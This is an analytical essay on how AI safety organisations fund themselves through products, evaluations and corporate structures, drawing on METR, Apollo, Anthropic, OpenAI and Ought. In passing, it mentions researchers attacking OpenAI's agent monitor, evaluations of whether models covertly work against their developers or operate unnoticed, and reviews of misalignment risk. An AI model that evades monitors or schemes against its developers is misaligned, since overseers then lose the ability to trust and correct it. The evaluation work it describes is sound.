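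This assumes that customers stay with the better monitor once the rival's is on sale. They will if they can see that it is better. But Hobbhahn expects mission-driven firms to do better mainly at anticipating severe failures, and customers find that hardest to check. If both monitors look the same in ordinary use and the rival's is cheaper, customers may switch as soon as it appears. If they do, the lab's contribution in the six-month case falls from 2.3 units to 0.5.

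So Hobbhahn is probably right that profit-seeking firms would build worse tools for extreme risks, but the same reason makes it hard for a better firm to keep its customers. A mission-driven company has to pay for the extra quality from its own margin unless someone who can recognise that quality, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, requires customers to buy it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require testing of advanced AI, could turn independent verification into a field of its own. Insurers can't easily price catastrophic AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment, and verification could give them one. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to care whether a monitor works in rare cases, at least for disasters small enough to insure.

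### Should evaluators take money from the companies they assess?

A company that buys a monitor wants it to find problems, but one that pays for an outside assessment may want the assessor to find none, especially if it plans to publish the result. A lenient assessment can also make S negative by doing more harm than no assessment, because the public, regulators and customers may trust a system they would otherwise have treated with caution.

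The best evidence on paid assessors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this arrangement with a reformed system, in which the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Under the reformed system, other inspectors also rechecked some of the auditors' measurements, and accurate auditors received a bonus in the second year.

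Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Auditors in the reformed system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the rules, and the plants reduced their pollution in response. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so Duflo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from how auditors were paid and how much from the checks on their work. It is also easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to check a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its developer.

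Financial auditing has had a similar problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. It also cites research finding that auditors who depend on their clients are systematically biased towards results that please management. Enron is an extreme case, but Accenture's position at Anthropic closely resembles Andersen's. In September 2026 the consulting firm agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools.

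Published assessments of an AI model can mislead even when every assessor is honest, if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared AI evaluation with credit ratings in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. Suppose an honest assessor has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous AI model. If a developer hires three assessors who make independent mistakes and publishes only the most favourable report, there is a 49% chance that the published report passes the model.

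METR says it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical advice to the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and few organisations could copy its policy at that scale.

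The policy doesn't make METR fully independent, because METR still needs developers to let it test unreleased models and receives large amounts of free computing from them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits encourage a "cordial relationship with AI companies". Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with employees of these companies. Infobae describes criticism of METR's closeness to the industry and notes that its staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

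METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with AI companies influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess whether AI agents might start operating without the developers' knowledge. METR allowed any company to withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. It also required a fairly strong reason to challenge what companies wanted to remove, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the final report.

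METR has also published findings that developers probably didn't welcome. In October 2026 it announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Dependence on access hasn't kept METR from criticising developers, though outsiders can't know how much more critical it would otherwise have been.

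*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a well-established industry. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result and won't take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer that dislikes a report can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

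A developer can punish METR or Apollo by withdrawing access, and it can also cut Apollo's income. An ordinary auditing firm reduces this danger by having hundreds of clients, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so an evaluator may get a large share of its revenue from one of them. Selling evaluations is therefore a worse way to fund alignment research than selling monitors, even though evaluations are closer to the research. An evaluator that can raise enough in donations should probably refuse developers' money. If it can't, taking their money under Apollo's rules is better than closing, provided it publishes who pays and how much.

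Developers have most of the power in either case. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about biology, had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release, although the two had agreed on five, according to NPR. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because they wanted companies to give them access again.

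*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool, much as in the Gujarat experiment, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

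Pooled funding would let an alignment organisation earn money from evaluations without pleasing any one developer. It wouldn't guarantee access, and METR's experience suggests that depending on developers for access is enough on its own to make an evaluator cautious. California passed laws in September 2026 to set standards for independent verification organisations and create a register of evaluators, but NPR reported that month that no law yet required developers to give outside evaluators access.

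## Does selling AI products speed up dangerous development?

Diversion harms only the lab that sells the product, but a product that speeds up AI development gives every alignment researcher less time to work before dangerous systems arrive, and governments less time to prepare. This harm is H in the earlier sum. It is hard to estimate because it depends on how many other people respond to the product. A company can cause it even if it keeps Leahy's promise not to try to lead.

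### How a product could speed up AI

A company speeds up AI most directly by building stronger models or discovering methods that help others build them. Anthropic removed many details from an outside report on how quickly it was improving its models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might also give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

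A product can also make existing models more profitable. Suppose a bank won't let an AI agent access customers' accounts until it can buy a tool that catches the agent's mistakes. Once the bank has the tool, it pays the model's developer for much more use, and the developer can spend that money on its next model.

A successful product can also draw investors and rivals into the field. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model it had finished training in early 2022, so releasing it that November added little to what AI could do. But within four months, Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Google had opened a competing chatbot to the public.

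Rivals can use a product to train their own models. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include other AI labs that train on Claude's answers.

Nobody seems to have measured these effects for individual products, so the table below is a judgement based on how each product works. The most exposed products come first.

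| Product | Helps build stronger models | Makes existing models more profitable | Attracts investors and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a company's own leading models | High | High | High |
| Training tasks and capability tests for AI developers | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that automate AI research, including safety research | High if developers adopt them | Low | Medium |
| Interpretability tools | Medium, since understanding a model can help improve it | Medium | Low |
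| Monitors and access limits for AI agents | Low | Medium to high | Low |
| Ordinary software built on other firms' models | Low | Medium | Low unless it sells very well |
| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Low | Low | Low |

Tools that automate safety research could also speed up dangerous development. An agent that can replicate an alignment experiment can probably also run experiments on making models more capable, and a developer that buys it may use it for both. Tests for dangerous behaviour, however, can delay a model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), OpenAI held back a new model that September after it did badly in safety evaluations.

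The low ratings for monitors and ordinary software get some support from *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), which proposes a definition of work that advances AI capabilities, so that a law or voluntary agreement could limit the computing power companies use for it. The paper treats work that needs little computing as negligible, and its definition can leave out narrow safety work and narrow product development. But because the definition concerns what a company does with its own computers, it doesn't count the money that a startup's product brings in for another company's computing.

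### Do good monitors make AI more profitable?

A reader of Hobbhahn's 2026 post who was thinking of building monitors worried that a "safety monitor" might in practice be a tool for making AI reliable enough for business. Without such tools, companies might use AI less, and AI developers would then earn less.

Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would plausibly make some AI applications more effective, since safety concerns partly limit those applications today. But he thought monitors were quite unlikely to advance the most capable models. They might help programmers outside the leading labs write code faster, but he considered the harm from that very small. He also doubted that a monitor built for another purpose would improve the best models more than the hundreds of people who work on them full-time. He judged the risk fairly low and the benefits high, and said Apollo had considered the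 question carefully before deciding to build monitors.

The reader replied that most of those hundreds of people weren't working on anything like monitors, so an outside company might still add something. But the reader mainly worried that useful monitors would make large models more profitable to develop, and that investors would notice, making the AI boom less likely to turn out to be a bubble.

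Hobbhahn's answer is convincing about stronger models but less convincing about developers' revenue. His case for safety products depends on businesses wanting them, and many will want them because they can then use AI for more things. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports a similar view from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, so his company's commercial success follows from building safe AI. If safety helps sell AI in this way, the argument that monitors will be a good business is also an argument that they will increase developers' revenue.

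The size of the effect depends on what customers would have done without a monitor. If a company was going to use AI agents anyway, the monitor makes it safer and AI developers earn nothing extra. If a company uses agents only because it can monitor them, it adds to developers' revenue and creates some new risk. A lab can find out which kind of customer it mostly has by asking customers what they were doing before they bought the monitor.

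### Why OpenAI took investors' money

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted to benefit humanity without needing to earn a financial return. They soon came to think this would require very large models. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effect on society.

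In March 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and a year later OpenAI was selling access to its models.

The limit lasted six years. In December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. Altman, its chief executive, added in a May 2025 letter to staff that the limit had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong AGI companies. Since October 2025 the subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint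 the subsidiary's directors.

OpenAI justified each step after 2015 by citing the cost of staying at the frontier. By 2025 it was also citing its competitors, some of which had entered the field or expanded in it because of ChatGPT's success. This is the strongest historical evidence that a product can start a race that later puts pressure on the company that made it.

OpenAI was working on stronger models before it sold products. It announced GPT-2, the language model that first brought it wide attention, in February 2019, a month before it created its for-profit subsidiary. Staying a nonprofit would have limited how much OpenAI could spend on this research, but wouldn't have made the research harmless.

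### What Anthropic's revenue pays for

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by a group that left OpenAI, argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some serious problems may appear only in systems with close to human abilities, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Studying these problems and methods requires models near the frontier, which cost far more than alignment donors were offering, but selling the models can cover the cost.

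Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, summarises the further argument that if labs that care about safety don't compete commercially at the frontier, labs that care less will set it. On this view, a careful lab at the frontier can hire the best alignment researchers, gain credibility with governments and publish practices for its rivals to copy. Anthropic has also argued that democracies, not authoritarian states, must lead AI development.

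Anthropic once gave up revenue to avoid speeding up AI development. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it began selling Claude in 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT had already started the AI boom by then, so Anthropic's restraint had delayed the boom by a few months at most.

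Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in the prospectus it published in October for its stock-market listing. It spent nearly $9 billion of this on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $693 million. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

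Customers therefore pay for frontier models, as Anthropic's argument requires, but it is less clear how much of that money funds safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that circulated in September. In the same draft, the company acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

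The best public figure comes from Anthropic, which measured what its research computers were doing during a sample week in July 2026. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power went to safety, or 12% counting only the research that AI did itself. When work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so these figures are on the low side.

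If half of Anthropic's computing bill for those six months paid for research, safety's 6% would come to about $270 million, slightly more than Apart's $250 million figure for AI safety in its comparison. No grant-funded lab has had a budget that large. The other $4.2 billion would have paid mostly for making models more capable. To defend this spending as good for safety, Anthropic has to show that most of the progress the $4.2 billion bought would have happened anyway, or that its influence on other developers and governments makes up for the progress that would not have.

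### Has Anthropic slowed anything down?

Anthropic made its clearest promise about speed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. The company had committed to slowing down or stopping unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, but it removed this commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like every developer to be required to do. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this a plan of action and not a set of commitments, and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

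Anthropic's prospectus shows why a company with customers finds it hard to slow down. In the September draft, Anthropic said that new models drive usage and revenue, so it must keep releasing them to remain competitive. Zvi reads the October version to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that its core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Mint counts $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, and the Los Angeles Times estimates that Anthropic must pay roughly $500 billion whether or not it uses what it has ordered. With commitments this large, Anthropic needs frontier models to maintain the revenue that was supposed to pay for them.

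The company has become faster, too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more computing power as well. He uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

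(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

so doubling the computing alone makes progress about 37% faster. If Tadepalli is right, sales matter more to the pace of AI than METR's estimate suggests, because sales help to buy computing power. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, credits revenue and funding with letting Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing faster than the world as a whole.

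In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show that the criticism is widespread, but they don't add evidence about how much Anthropic has sped up AI.

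In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again found the risk low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, doubling the speed of improvement uses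 up the margin of safety twice as fast.

Amodei has answered critics by listing choices that cost Anthropic money. The list, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that the costs were substantial. Anthropic also reported in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

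Amodei also called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, and in November he proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. These rules could do more than Anthropic's own restraint because they would also apply to its rivals. Governments are more likely to listen to a leading developer than to a small nonprofit, though they may not listen to either. After the September call, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules.

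Anthropic's products have probably sped up AI, though by less than its revenue suggests, since many of its customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether a less careful company in the same position would have sped it up more. Influence over laws and rivals could outweigh the harm, but so far there is better evidence for the harm than for that influence.

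### What can these cases show about a small lab?

A small lab that sells software built on another firm's models doesn't train frontier models. It brings developers money mainly by paying for access and by making AI more useful to its customers. The lab can measure the first contribution from its bills. If it earns $10 million a year and spends $3 million on model fees, the fees are less than 0.01% of what Anthropic earned in nine months of 2026. A very successful lab would matter more. The Los Angeles Times reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers.

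The two kinds of company also have different purposes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". An alignment organisation that sells a monitor has no such reason to develop advanced AI, so it can drop a harmful product without abandoning its purpose.

Both companies worried about races from the beginning, and both later removed a limit they had placed on themselves. A small lab that plans to train its own models near the state of the art, as Conjecture did in 2022, should expect the same pressure to loosen its limits if it succeeds, and its founders' sincerity won't be enough to resist it.

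The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor guide to how much a small lab's product would speed up AI, because both are among the most successful startups in history. ChatGPT also showed investors a market that few had taken seriously. A new monitoring product would join an industry in which one developer has already committed hundreds of billions of dollars, so a modest success is unlikely to change many investors' minds.

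### How much speed-up is too much?

Even a tiny effect can matter, because H applies to the whole world, while a product's gain applies to one lab. In the proportional case with no diversion, the invented lab's product was worth $1.8 million more research a year than the grant. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on alignment research, and each day of that research before dangerous AI arrives is equally valuable. If a product brings that arrival forward by one day, the world loses about $2.7 million of research.

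If W is the world's yearly research and a is the fraction of a year by which each year of selling the product brings dangerous AI forward, then

H = a × W

and the lab's gain disappears when a reaches 1.8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.18%. That is about 16 hours. A speed-up of less than a fifth of one percent would cancel a 60% increase in the lab's average research budget.

A successful monitor could come close to this. At the 20% margin used earlier, an average research budget of $4.8 million requires $24 million of revenue. Eric's guess about risk budgets implies that companies will spend roughly $10 to $20 on AI for every dollar they spend on managing its risks. If a quarter of that AI spending depends on the monitor, each dollar the lab earns could bring AI developers as much as $5 in extra revenue, or $120 million in total.

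If all of it goes to Anthropic, which was earning about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue rises by 0.18%. If its research computing rises by the same percentage, its progress speeds up by 0.08% according to Tadepalli's formula, and if the whole field speeds up as much, H is about $800,000 a year. The product is still worth $1 million more than the grant. But if the lab also loses 20% of its research value to diversion, the product's advantage falls to about $40,000, which is too small to be meaningful given how rough these numbers are.

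H could easily be ten times smaller or larger. It is smaller if another company would have sold an equally good monitor, or if rivals don't keep pace with Anthropic. Epoch AI also expects the leading labs to take up a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on how many chips factories can make, so extra revenue would buy less extra computing. H could be larger because the estimate leaves out the time that governments lose, as well as investors, who may respond to rising sales by investing far more than the sales bring in. The estimate may also undervalue research in the final months, when researchers could study the most dangerous models.

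A lab can reduce H by choosing customers who already use AI heavily and need to use it more safely. Regulation could reduce it much further. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI by moving developers' computing power away from capabilities research. In their example, that research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Under a limit like this, developers could earn more from safer AI but could not freely spend the extra money on building stronger models faster.

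## What lies between a grant-funded nonprofit and a venture-backed company?

Leahy's plan involved both selling products to customers and selling shares to investors, but an organisation can do either without the other. Conjecture had investors but no customers when it announced itself, while many charities charge fees and have no investors.

Customers pull research towards whatever they will pay for, but they set no deadline for selling the company. Investors want growth and, eventually, an exit through a sale or stock-market listing. American startups from 2011 to 2023 took five to eight years on average to get from their first venture investment to an exit, according to figures cited by the legal scholar Gad Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). A founder who takes venture capital today should therefore expect pressure to sell or list the company in the early 2030s.

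The table compares five arrangements under American rules.

| Form | Who controls it | Money it may take | Tax | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that charges fees | A board, with no owners | Gifts, grants, fees and loans, but no equity investment | None on income from its mission, 21% on profit from unrelated business; donors can deduct gifts | Easy, since it can stop charging |
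| Nonprofit that owns a company | The nonprofit's board, as long as it can appoint the company's directors | Gifts for the nonprofit; revenue and equity investment for the company | The company pays 21% on profit | Hard once outsiders own shares |
| Company that lives on client work | Its owners, usually the founders | Revenue and loans | Corporate tax on profit, or income tax for the owners | Easy, since the owners can change course at any time |
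| Public benefit corporation (PBC) with investors | Directors, most of whom the shareholders choose | Revenue, equity investment and some grants | 21% on profit; donors can't deduct gifts | Hard, since somebody has to buy out the investors |
| Nonprofit that spins off its product | Two separate boards | Gifts for the nonprofit; revenue and equity investment for the new company | Each pays according to its own form | Hard, since staff and technology have left |

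A young company that spends all its money on researchers and computing has little profit to tax, so the tax deduction for donors can matter much more than the tax on profit.

### Charging fees as a nonprofit

Manifund, a nonprofit platform through which donors fund projects, covers most of its costs by taking 5% of the donations it handles. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* explains that it could drop the fee and ask donors for support instead. Manifund prefers the fee because its income then depends on how useful donors and grantees find the platform, and if they stop using it, Manifund will close.

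With a 5% fee, Manifund needs $20 million of donations to cover every $1 million of its costs. Fee revenue shows whether people like the platform, but not whether the projects they fund do any good. Woods made the same objection to relying on customers' feedback. The fee also gives Manifund little protection from a crash, since its revenue would fall along with donations.

Coworking spaces, conferences and job boards can charge other AI safety organisations. The fees help the organisation that collects them but add little to the field's total funds, because many customers pay with grants. Charging may still improve how the field spends its money, because a lab that pays for its desks has more reason to object if they aren't worth the price than a lab that gets them free.

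A nonprofit can seek revenue without becoming a company. Apollo Research was asking to be paid for its evaluations in November 2025, two months before it announced that it was becoming a company. A nonprofit has to become a company only if it wants to sell shares, usually because it needs a lot of money before a product earns any. Two engineers can build a small testing tool on a grant, but a product team of 30 that costs $300,000 per person each year and earns nothing for three years needs $27 million. Few donors would pay that for software that customers might not want.

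### Living on client work

A company can also do without investors if it starts with work that customers pay for straight away. AE Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles, has worked this way since 2016. Its 150 or so staff have built many things for clients, including pricing software for an airline and a system that turns messy invoices into usable data. The profits fund alignment research and the company's own ventures, one of which it sold for millions of dollars. AE Studio argues that because it has no outside investors, nobody can tell it to stop funding the research.

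A consultancy mostly sells its employees' time, so it grows slowly. To provide $3 million a year for research, the size of the invented lab's grant, 150 employees would have to bring in an average profit of $20,000 each. To provide $6 million, the company would need about twice as many employees or much higher prices. A tenfold increase is therefore unlikely, but the income should be steadier than a startup's, which a lab with square-root returns has good reason to prefer.

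The independence of AE Studio's owners also means that nobody can make them keep funding alignment research. They could close the research team if they lost interest in alignment, or if a bad year forced them to choose between researchers and the consultants who bring in the money. The team's funding depends on the owners' convictions, much as a grant depends on a donor's.

AE Studio has also founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, whose funders include the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Outsiders can pay for research through the foundation without owning part of the consultancy. The consultancy also contributes its own money, which gives the research a source of income that doesn't depend on grant-makers. For a team that can sell its skills by the hour, this seems a better first step than venture capital, though client work still takes researchers' time away from research.

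### Moving a product out of a nonprofit

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, built Elicit, a tool that uses language models to find scientific papers and extract information from them. In September 2023 it moved Elicit into a new public benefit corporation. The staff moving to the company could have gained from a low price, so Ought (2023) left the decision to three directors with no conflict of interest: Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Paul Christiano. They had advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation of the intellectual property. A charity has to use its property for its charitable purpose, so it can't simply give that property to its founders' new company.

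Elicit raised $9 million in its first round, led by the venture fund Fifty Years, when more than 200,000 researchers were using the tool each month. In February 2025 it announced another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. By then the number of monthly users had doubled.

Ought almost stopped operating. The sale protected the value of the nonprofit's property, but most of its staff, including its researchers, left for Elicit. Its board expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit for its investors. Ought's directors believed that Elicit was the best way to pursue their mission of using machine learning to help people reach good answers to hard questions, but anyone who had valued Ought mainly for its research would consider most of that work lost to the product.

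Ought holds shares in Elicit, so it will gain if the company succeeds. Suppose a nonprofit's technology is worth $2 million and the company that wants it is worth $20 million. The nonprofit could take $2 million in cash or a tenth of the shares. If the company's value later rises to $200 million, those shares will be worth $20 million, or less if the company has issued new ones since. If the company fails, they will be worth nothing. Shares make more sense for a nonprofit like Ought, whose staff have mostly gone and which has little to spend cash on, while cash is better for one that still has researchers to pay.

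A nonprofit can also keep control of its company, as OpenAI's foundation does with only about a quarter of the shares. When OpenAI was planning this structure, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) valued the foundation's future stake at more than $100 billion. The stake gives the foundation money to spend on its mission, but also a financial reason not to restrain the company. If the foundation ordered a delay that cut the share price by 10%, it would lose at least $10 billion that it could have given away.

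### Apollo's change of January 2026

Apollo Research started in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, the charity Rethink Priorities, which let it take donations before it had its own legal structure. In their founding announcement, Apollo's staff said that whether it became a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether they could find a product that would both sell and increase safety. They would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money because they were wary of the incentives created by selling audits. They had enough money to begin but were $1.4 million short for the first year.

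On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand at scale as a nonprofit. It also believed that safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, and that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

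Apollo didn't say that grants had run out. Like Leahy in 2022, it wanted to grow faster than it thought a nonprofit could. But Apollo already had nearly three years of published work, and it planned to sell monitors for AI agents, which are much closer to its research than a transcription program was to Conjecture's.

Fifty Years, which had backed Elicit, led Apollo's seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares). The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors wanted more shares than Apollo was selling. Apollo didn't disclose how much it raised. It has a rule against taking investment from organisations it evaluates, which excluded the leading AI developers.

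The investors' money was for building the product. Apollo set up a separate product team to turn its research into software, and said it would expand the research too. Philanthropy would continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. Foundations have to be careful here, because a $1 million grant for research that Apollo would have done anyway frees $1 million for the product and so benefits the shareholders. Grants for work that shareholders wouldn't fund, such as advice to governments, avoid this problem.

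Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take from the nonprofit, and paid the nonprofit that amount. It hadn't settled the nonprofit's future, but said the remaining money would serve the original mission, perhaps by supporting other work on evaluations or scheming. It had also warned foundations in earlier discussions that it might become a PBC, so they could consider this when deciding whether to fund research that a company might later own.

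To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors". These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

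By May 2026 Apollo had a product, Watcher, that blocks unwanted actions by AI coding agents and helps security teams analyse failures afterwards. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team whose research and product parts feed into each other. They are less separate than the January announcement suggested, and the arrangement resembles the single team at Conjecture that built models and served customers. This may work well for monitoring, because Apollo can study the failures of customers' agents and intends to publish what it learns. But it gives less protection against the gradual drift that Hobbhahn warned about in 2023.

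The founder has also moved part of his time to the product. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn, the chief executive, under monitoring and product, while Alexander Meinke runs research. But Apollo still does a lot of work that no Watcher customer asked for. It studies whether reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on longer tasks makes models more misaligned, and it planned to open a Washington office that June to work on policy.

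Apollo has kept working with developers since becoming a company. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two of them, Apollo and Goodfire, are companies and the other two, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits, so OpenAI evidently didn't regard legal form as decisive. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch this behaviour. It is too early to tell whether becoming a company has helped or harmed Apollo's research.

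### How far do these safeguards bind a company?

The directors of a PBC in Delaware, where most American startups register, have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Weiss explains that courts will accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, and no one has reported such a case in Delaware.

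Public benefit corporation status allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require them to. If directors closed an alignment team to save money for the product, a lawsuit would probably fail as long as they had considered the public benefit and decided that the company's survival served it best. A lawsuit would probably also fail if they turned down a profitable contract because they thought it dangerous.

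Weiss argues that directors of ordinary companies already have most of this freedom. They can say that unsafe products are bad for business in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. Venture investors also rarely sue founders, because other founders would then avoid their money. So PBC status adds only a little protection. The open letter *Not for Private Gain*, in which AI researchers and others opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, called a PBC's duty to its public benefit "toothless in practice". Even Manifund, which encourages people to found companies, thinks the form helps somewhat against investor pressure but is "definitely not sufficient".

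A mission director can do more than a statement of purpose, because a director sees the company's plans and can object before it acts. But one director out of three, or two out of six, can lose every vote. Apollo's announcement doesn't mention a veto or specify who can appoint or remove mission directors. If shareholders can replace a mission director who opposes them, the seat offers little protection when Apollo would most need it.

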